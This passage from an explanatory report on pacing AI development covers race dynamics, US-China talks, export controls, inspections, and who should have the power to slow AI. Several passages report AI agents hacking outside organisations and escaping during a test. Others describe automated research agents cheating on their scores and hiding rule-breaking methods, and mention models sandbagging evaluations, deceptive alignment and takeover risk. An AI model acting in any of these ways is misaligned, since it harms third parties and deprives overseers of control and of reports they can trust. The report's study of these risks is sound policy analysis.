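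The two sides also disagree about how much work remains. Amodei thinks a year or two could achieve a great deal, while Lifland expects the work to take many years and calls the companies' plans to speed it up with AI "nebulous". Mowshowitz says Amodei believes "operational excellence" and a moderate amount of caution will be enough. He agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts the same about future ones without arguing for it. If Amodei is right, most of the remaining work is careful engineering and a year is enough to do much of it, but a year might achieve very little if an unsolved scientific problem remains.

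### The overhang objection

A pause in training might not stop chips and training methods from improving. When it ended, companies could use all the improvements at once, and AI would make a sudden jump instead of advancing gradually. People call the unused improvements an overhang. Astral Codex Ten explains that the jump could be worse than steady progress because developers would go straight to a far more powerful system without first finding and fixing problems in simpler ones.

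Suppose that each year better chips double the amount of training a fixed budget buys, and better methods double it again. A government imposes a limit for two years, and companies train the largest model they can afford as soon as the limit ends. The table shows the size of the largest training run relative to the start, counting improvements in methods.

| Time | No limit | Limit on training | Limit on training and research | Limit on training, research and chips |
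|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After 1 year | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After 2 years, as the limit ends | 16 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| After 3 years | 64 | 64 | 16 | 4 |

If the limit covers only training, the model of size 16 arrives on the same date as it would have without a limit. Researchers gain no time to prepare for it and lose the chance to study the model of size 4. If the limit also covers research into better methods, later models arrive a year late and the jump is only fourfold. The full two-year delay lasts, with no jump at the end, only if all three stop.

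The growth rates are invented, and the assumption that a training limit leaves everything else unchanged favours the objection. A halt to training would slow research into methods a little, because researchers would have fewer large models to test ideas on. Chipmakers might also invest less if their biggest customers could not use new chips for training.

The usual reply is to design the limit with the overhang in mind. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute used for AI research, which would slow both training and the discovery of better methods. Governments could also restrict chips. When Alexander tried drastic computing restrictions in an online forecasting tool, he could push its date for transformative AI from 2040 to 2070 at most. Or a government could lift the limit in steps and test the models at each step. Belrose expected this to be politically difficult, because countries outside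 the agreement would be catching up and pressure would grow to lift the limit quickly.

Wider limits could also hinder safety research. Belrose warned that governments might require approval for safety research that can also improve capabilities, which would slow it substantially. The limits that best prevent a jump could therefore obstruct the safety research that justifies the delay. IFP proposes a more selective plan, in which the government would set thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated research. Companies that crossed one would get incentives from the government to move computing and staff into safety research, protecting society, or serving customers. Someone would still have to decide which projects count as safety research.

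The overhang objection is strongest against a fixed pause that covers only training. It is weaker against pacing, in which companies keep releasing and studying somewhat stronger models, so less improvement accumulates unused. OpenAI took a similar approach when it restarted training in August, observing its models in smaller runs before attempting the largest one.

### Safety from building and competing

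Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks developers already have good reasons to make AI safe. People won't want agents that don't do what they're asked, so a company that neglects alignment will fall behind. It could also face large legal claims if its models cause harm. Kanchwala reports in *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'* that Zuckerberg offered Meta as evidence. Meta delayed its AI assistant, Muse, by several months to improve its safety and security, without first asking competitors to do the same. It also uses most of its computing power to serve customers rather than to pursue recursive self-improvement.

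Zuckerberg thus accepts that extra time can make a product safer, but wants each company to decide when to take it. His point about computing power also resembles IFP's plan to move resources from automated research to serving users. IFP would have the government encourage this shift when research became dangerous, whereas Zuckerberg relies on companies to choose it.

Jensen Huang calls safety an engineering problem and says companies do not have to trade it for speed. They can build good test environments and refuse to release anything they have not found safe (정, 2026, *“AI 속도 조절” vs “기술로 해결”*, roughly "Pace AI" versus "Solve it with technology"). Faster development can also help, because new techniques and more capable tools improve testing. Huang told the same audience that the industry needs no new laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*).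 Yet in August he said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control, and a few weeks later he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

Altman's position is between Huang's and Amodei's. He is very confident that the industry can develop AI safely, but says companies must be ready to slow down or stop if they no longer can. 赵 reports in *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望* (roughly "The AI industry can handle safety risks") that Altman expects some accidents and wants companies to report and learn from them, as airlines do. Constantin (2026) reports in *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says* that Altman thinks a company's commitment to safety should not depend on what its rivals do.

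Competition probably fixes many faults that customers notice. A company will lose customers if its agent deletes their files. But the companies that OpenAI's agents attacked in July had not chosen to use those agents, which had not reached the market. Customers may even prefer some faults, such as a model that agrees with them when they are wrong. A model could also behave well towards the people who control it while pursuing other aims, in which case good reviews would be weak evidence of its alignment.

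Legal claims can address some of the harms that customers don't see. Mowshowitz considers these claims vital but insufficient, because a company's incentives don't match the public's. A company also can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns. Altman's comparison of AI with aviation has a similar limit, since airlines can learn from a crash only because the industry survives it. He also credits federal regulators with making flying safe, which is a reason to doubt that companies can make AI safe on their own.

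Amodei's "race to the top" relies on competition too. He admits that it works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field, so he also wants limits on speed. Zuckerberg thinks the incentives are strong enough without such limits.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

If AI can do alignment research, more of it can be done in a given period. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten common faults in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them. Each attempt took about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the results on several public tests and rejected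 methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods improved results on tests they had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

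The comparison favoured the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the researchers could not. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes a lucky score more likely. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent reran the same method for another chance at a higher score, though a few agents tried to hide methods that broke the rules.

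In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The result is relevant to plans to have each model help align the next, but Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5.

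Supporters of acceleration can point out that none of this would have been possible with the models of 2023. More capable models make better safety researchers, as Huang's argument predicts. Supporters of pacing can answer that cheap, fast research makes each extra month more valuable. The experiment cannot settle who is right because it did not compare a slowdown with continued development.

It also does not address the pause advocates' main worry. The agents worked on known faults with existing tests, and none of the ten tasks involved a group of agents organising an attack like the one in July. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, so nobody knows how long they would last as development continued.

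The same researchers expect alignment to become harder to automate. The agents could try many methods because each trial took half an hour. More serious faults might appear only after an AI system has worked for days, and testing a fix would also take days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Adding more AI researchers would not fully solve this, because they would still have to wait for the results. Slowing capabilities would give those experiments time to finish, if companies ran them.

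## Whether one side can slow without losing to another

A slowdown gives safety researchers more time to work, but it also gives time to any rival who keeps going. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

Bessent is right only if China would keep going when the United States slowed and could catch up on its own. The benefit of getting ahead would also have to outweigh the danger of rushing, and the United States would have to be unable to speed up again in time.

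### One payoff in the race argument

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to slow AI development or race. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for each country.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 8 each | US 2, China 9 |
| **US races** | US 9, China 2 | 4 each |

Suppose that if China slows, the United States gets a payoff of 9 by racing and 8 by slowing, and that if China races, the United States gets 4 by racing and 2 by slowing. Racing is better either way. The same is true for China, so both race and get 4 each, when both could have got 8 by slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to slow doesn't help, because each country gains by breaking its promise.

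Suppose instead that a country racing alone is likely to cause a serious accident and suffer from it, so that racing alone is worth only 6. The United States should still race if China races, but it now does better by slowing if China slows. Mutual slowing and mutual racing are then both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone, and the outcome depends on trust. With these numbers, the United States should slow if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same. If racing alone is worth 7, it needs to be more than two-thirds sure. At 8 or above, even certainty that China will slow is not enough.

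Part of the dispute over slowing AI is about how much a country gains by racing alone. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", which Benedict Collins of TechRadar quotes, implies that this value is very high. People who expect a rushed AI system to escape human control think it is low. They may also think an accident is likely when both countries race, which would bring the value of mutual racing below 4. If mutual racing is worth 1 and racing alone is worth 6, a country does better by slowing, whatever its rival does.

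Bessent's reason for not pausing makes more sense in the second game, because in the first the United States should race even if China would pause. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made this point in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Chinese cooperation could change Bessent's mind on an optimistic reading, but would make no difference on a pessimistic one.

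### Why more teams and more knowledge can add danger

Countries and companies also choose how careful to be while they race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

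A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s · e to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the cost balance when

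s = µ / (e · n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them, when they are more hostile, and when skill matters less than cutting corners (a small µ).

Teams that know more about capabilities usually take more risks. A team that knows it is weak may gamble by dropping precautions, and a leader may do the same if it knows that a rival is close behind. With µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

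| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

But adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats many others. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. When skill and enmity are both low, it can also be safer for each team to know every team's capability than to know only its own.

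The model is only about knowledge of capabilities, so it does not by itself count against letting outsiders into AI companies. A published benchmark score could push a trailing company to hurry, but evidence that a rival is keeping its safety promises could help teams agree to be careful together. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that such agreements could prevent a race to the bottom.

The model also assumes that the winner takes everything and that safety always slows development, which Zuckerberg and Huang dispute. It applies to companies as much as to countries, so American companies would still have reasons to cut corners on safety if China dropped out of the race.

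### What Washington and Beijing have said

Collins reports that China's government described the American companies' call for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei had written in his September essay that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. A country that is behind can easily see a slowdown proposed by the leader as a way to stay ahead.

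Around the start of September, according to the Center for American Progress, Chinese state television set out two conditions for talks: the two countries should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and any rules should bind American companies too. The think tank points out that the United States already meets much of the second condition, because it has restricted the release of American models but not of Chinese ones that anyone can download.

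Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. Before the meeting, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi said at the summit that AI must always remain under human control (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify. The White House also announced that both sides would now call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's State Council kept calling it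 AI when it confirmed the agreement (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In mid-November the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

A hotline could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If OpenAI's agents had broken into Chinese companies in July, Beijing might have mistaken the break-ins for an American attack. But a hotline would not slow AI development, and the day after the White House announced it, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also did not want to combine efforts with China, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

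Three days later Trump said that governing AI jointly with Xi would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that a moratorium would lose the race to China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of respondents thought it would be good to slow AI development. By 2 October Trump had again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord with the heads of six American companies (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)).

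His administration nevertheless continued the dialogue. In November Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks, as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports. They also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement does not address how quickly companies develop AI. On the same trip Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation", though he admitted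 that the technology had "some bad elements" (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)).

Xi had made a similar appeal before the Washington summit, in a speech at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, Beijing's response to an American initiative on AI supply chains. According to the Center for American Progress, some experts took the speech as a hint that China might restrict models that anyone can download if they caused security problems.

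None of this proves that China would slow down. Xi talks about keeping AI under control, not developing it more slowly, and in Shenzhen he also called it an engine of growth and urged wider use. But Bessent's claim that China won't pause is untested too, since the United States has not publicly offered to slow down if China does.

The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing might be interested for selfish reasons. The Communist Party mainly wants to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The party probably believes it can manage Chinese companies and fears that an American company will rush out a dangerous model. The think tank therefore wanted American officials to open the talks with a technical briefing on the July break-ins. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, was less hopeful, telling ABC News that both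 countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

### Would slowing American companies also slow China?

The AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, argues that the United States could slow down for a while without China's agreement, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American ones. They train their models on the answers of stronger American models, which is called distillation, and they use methods that Americans discovered. They might also steal whole models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal.

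The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. If China were about to become dominant, the United States could speed up again. During a slowdown, American companies could improve their security, which is currently too weak to keep out a determined government. If they raced ahead instead, China might just steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it.

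On this argument, slowing alone is worth more than the 2 it was given in the game above. If its value is above 4 and racing alone is worth 6, slowing is the better choice whatever China does.

In the group's illustrative example, a full-speed transition to AI that outperforms top experts would carry a 75% risk of an AI takeover. A well-run American slowdown might keep the United States ahead while cutting that risk to about 40%, which is still enormous.

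Critics can object that nobody has measured how much China depends on American research. China has excellent researchers, and it could keep copying the best existing American models for some time because they would stay on sale. One version of the group's plan would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers. Speeding up again might also take months. If the government needed three months to recognise that China was catching up and companies needed another three to restart large training runs, half of the year would be gone.

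A slowdown could also leave Americans more exposed to Chinese AI. Bessent told CNBC that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. A country that uses up its lead by slowing down now may also not have one later, when AI is more dangerous and an extra month matters more. The AI Futures Project takes this objection seriously, though it notes the opposite could happen if security improves during the slowdown.

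Even if the estimate is right, a year is much less time than Lifland thinks alignment needs. The group therefore treats an American slowdown as a first step towards the international one described in *AI 2040: Plan A*. If the United States and China slowed together, they might gain years or even decades. A large stock of unused computing power would also build up during a long agreement, and *AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" in case the deal collapses.

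### Export controls

Export controls slow China without its consent. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic believes that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It also thinks talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed when that lead is large.

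The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.6. But export controls could increase both the lead and the enmity. If they raised the lead to 0.4 and the enmity to 0.8, the safety level would fall to 0.5.

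Chinese state television had asked for security to be kept separate from competition. US chip controls make that harder because Beijing regards them as an attempt to hold back Chinese development. The Commerce Department tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and they now also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent advanced chips. The best Nvidia chip that China can buy with a licence is still the H200, which is not Nvidia's most advanced.

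The controls may also encourage China to make its own chips. Anthropic sees little evidence that China will catch up this way. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own supply, and he thinks China is probably many years behind. If both are wrong, the United States will lose its main means of slowing China.

A bigger lead makes it easier to be cautious, but the leader may still choose not to be. In the model, a leader with a comfortable lead has nothing to gain by cutting corners. But several American companies are close together at the front, so even if the United States is far ahead of China, each company may have almost no lead over the next. Trump has also tightened controls on China while refusing to slow American companies, using the lead to stay ahead rather than to be more careful.

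### What inspectors could check

Inspection can make slowing worthwhile even if racing while the other country slows is worth 9. Suppose the two countries choose again every month, and each returns to racing permanently if it catches the other cheating. A cheater gets 9 instead of 8 each month until it is caught, a gain of one point, and 4 instead of 8 each month afterward, a loss of four. A country therefore benefits from cheating only if it stays hidden for more than four-fifths of the remaining time.

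This calculation fails if a few months' head start would settle the contest for good, as Trump's remark about winning suggests. Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage, and dislikes the word "race" because it implies a finish line. If Anthropic is right, quick inspections would be a strong deterrent.

Training runs are easy to hide, as Favaro and Clark warned, but inspectors could still check some things fairly well. Most of the checks in this table come from the AI Futures Project.

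| What a rival wants to know | Possible check | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a known data centre trains models | Monitors on its network, or equipment altered so that it can only run finished models | Tampering by the government that controls the site |
| How much computing goes into research | Inspectors inside companies | Capabilities work presented as safety research |
| How capable unreleased models are | Outside tests | Models trained to do badly on purpose |
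| Whether secret data centres exist | Records of where chips went | Smuggled, older or home-made chips |
| Whether researchers have found better methods | Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Ideas that people keep to themselves |

Software checks that might be enough within the United States would need support from hardware between countries, because a government can interfere with equipment in ways that a company probably wouldn't. The AI Futures Project thinks that if a model underperforms on purpose, inspectors could usually expose this by training it further on the task being tested. Human inspectors might learn trade secrets, but AI systems could do some of the inspecting and have their memories erased afterwards.

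Secret data centres are a harder problem, and they matter more under a stricter agreement. Suppose each country may use 5% of its declared chips for capabilities research. A country that uses its full allowance, plus secret chips equal to 10% of its declared total, is using three times as many chips for research as the agreement allows.

Until rivals' compliance can be verified, Amodei would rely on a coalition of democracies. Jordan Ryan argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026) that verification requires access to wherever the danger is, including rival countries. Nuclear inspections were designed for rivals as well as friends. Ryan concedes that biological weapons are a discouraging precedent, because a decade of talks on inspecting for them collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. He concludes that governments should start designing AI inspections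 early.

Without such preparation, a sudden agreement would have to rely on crude measures. The AI Futures Project thinks each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time, including those that serve ordinary customers. If governments had already altered data centres so they could only run finished models, those customers could keep using AI while training stopped.

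## Who should have the power to slow AI

People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about who should be allowed to slow it. On 18 September 2026, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between these companies controlled its safety. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't mind a company slowing down on its own but object to rivals deciding together, because subscribers would then get less for their money than under competition. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and wanted the government to mediate such talks, or at least allow them.

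The decision could rest with the companies, outside evaluators, a government regulator or the courts.

| Who decides | On what evidence | Penalty | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Everything it knows about its own models | None, apart from bad publicity | It speeds up again when a rival gets close |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the company lets them see | A critical report | They depend on the company for access, pay or future jobs |
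| A government regulator | Required tests and audits, plus secret intelligence | Fines, or a ban on using the model | It has too few experts, or officials punish companies they dislike |
| A court | What each side can prove | An order to stop, or damages | It rules too late, or on models that nobody uses any more |

Most real proposals combine several of these, so the dispute is often about who has the last word.

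### Company discretion and the White House accord

David Sacks left the decision to the companies when he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. There is a good case for this. A company knows its own models best and can stop immediately, without waiting for Congress. If it is too cautious, it slows only itself. Anthropic showed that a company can act alone when it delayed its next training run, though its own researchers had warned that slowing down alone mostly changes who is in the lead.

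On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta and Huang for Nvidia, along with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, in which each company makes four commitments:

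1. It sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. It gives an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. It has an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work.
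4. It appoints an independent committee of its board of directors, which receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements, as Mascellino noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

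Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

None of the four commitments concerns speed, so a company could keep all of them while developing AI as fast as it can. They also don't require a company to publish its auditor's findings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Evidently, an internal team can find a problem and still be overruled. The board committee is supposed to prevent this, but it is also part of the company. The accord might matter more in court,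 where a plaintiff could cite it as the industry's own account of what a careful developer does.

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, had objected to self-policing two weeks earlier. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks he puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his worries, since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He would rather the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, used its existing powers. By the end of September the FTC had confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers.

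Karpf overstates his case when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had already asked in June for the government to have the power to block models. But a month after Karpf's article, a leaked bill gave people a reason to share his suspicion about the details.

### Outside evaluators

Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

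Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic and that the company could take away any authority METR has.

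Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, and her colleague Sarah Myers West argued in 2025 that the public should decide democratically how much danger to human life is acceptable, but that AI companies and AI safety organisations had taken over those decisions. If they are right, an evaluator who takes no money from a company may still share its assumptions about which risks matter.

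METR's record in 2026 is evidence against some of this criticism. It said that Anthropic's models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to say. But Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could read, and if METR had found something much worse, it could have done little except say so. The critics' point about authority is therefore stronger than their point about honesty.

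A law could give evaluators more authority by requiring every frontier company to admit them, as Amodei wants. The government could also do the evaluations itself. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that there are only about five frontier developers. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), she suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

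### A government regulator

Khan was examining a plan for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June. Under this plan, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate every frontier model before release, but it could not block any of them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a shortage of staff at the agency would not hold up a release.

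The plan would also override state laws on frontier AI. Khan warns that Congress could override them quickly, while CAISI would need years to work out how to measure things like recursive self-improvement. In the meantime, there might be no working state or federal law.

Amodei's proposal, published eight days later, went further because the government could block a model that failed its tests. A bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress made this power much harder to use. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, lists what the government would have to show before it could block a model:

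- The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

Shakeel Hashim explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) that the court would decide whether to block the model "without deference" to the department or to the evaluators who had tested it. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", noticed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

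Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Politico the draft represented the proposals it had been promoting since June. But the draft's rules for evaluators were weaker than those Amodei had proposed in June, when he wanted the government to authorise and inspect any private organisation that tested models. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves, and the companies they tested could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

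Hashim compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July. Their bill requires evaluators to be licensed and makes dangerous models easier to block. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft might even make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under current law, because state legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model over catastrophic risks. But he prefers Anthropic's provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on automated research.

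Anthropic had reasons to fear a regulator with broad discretion. In June the Trump administration placed export controls on the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before letting them return (Forlini, 2026). The Center for American Progress calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The episode shows that a government can stop a model quickly and without a published safety standard for the company to meet.

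The administration has since set up a voluntary review of new models. According to PPC Land, a draft order would have given it 90 days to examine each model, but Trump delayed signing after the industry and Sacks objected, and the final order allowed 30 days. The administration completed the detailed rules in August and kept them private. Fortune (2026) reports that companies that work with models anyone can download were unsure whether they could take part. Some worried that customers would switch to closed models that appeared to have government approval.

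Hashim sees the leaked bill as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government that has targeted it. A court hearing would give it that protection. But when the evidence is thin, the result depends mostly on who has the burden of proof. Suppose experts have evidence worth 5% that a model is dangerous and 15% that it is safe, and the other 80% is unknown. The company can release the model if the government must prove danger, but not if the company must prove safety.

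METR's review of Anthropic's July models was a real case of this kind, because METR thought the risk was low but that the company's report could not rule out misalignment. Anthropic's draft would let those models stay on sale, but Altman's rule that developers need an "extremely strong case" for human control might not. One compromise would be to let an agency suspend a model immediately for a few weeks, then require the agency to convince a court before extending the suspension.

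Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would rewrite the part of the draft about state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. Amodei's November principles did restore licences for evaluators.

The European Union already has a regulator with some of these powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, and require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

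The EU's AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations, but legal experts dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) notes. One difficulty may be that the Act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Europe's rules are stricter than America's, but they too mainly cover products, and they do not limit how fast a company may improve its models.

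### Courts

On 12 November, four American nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). No regulator had done this. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

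The nonprofits rely on a California law against unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny, they want the court to find five things unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement;
- building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying systems that break into other people's computers;
- deploying systems that their developers could lose control of.

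They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the community at large.

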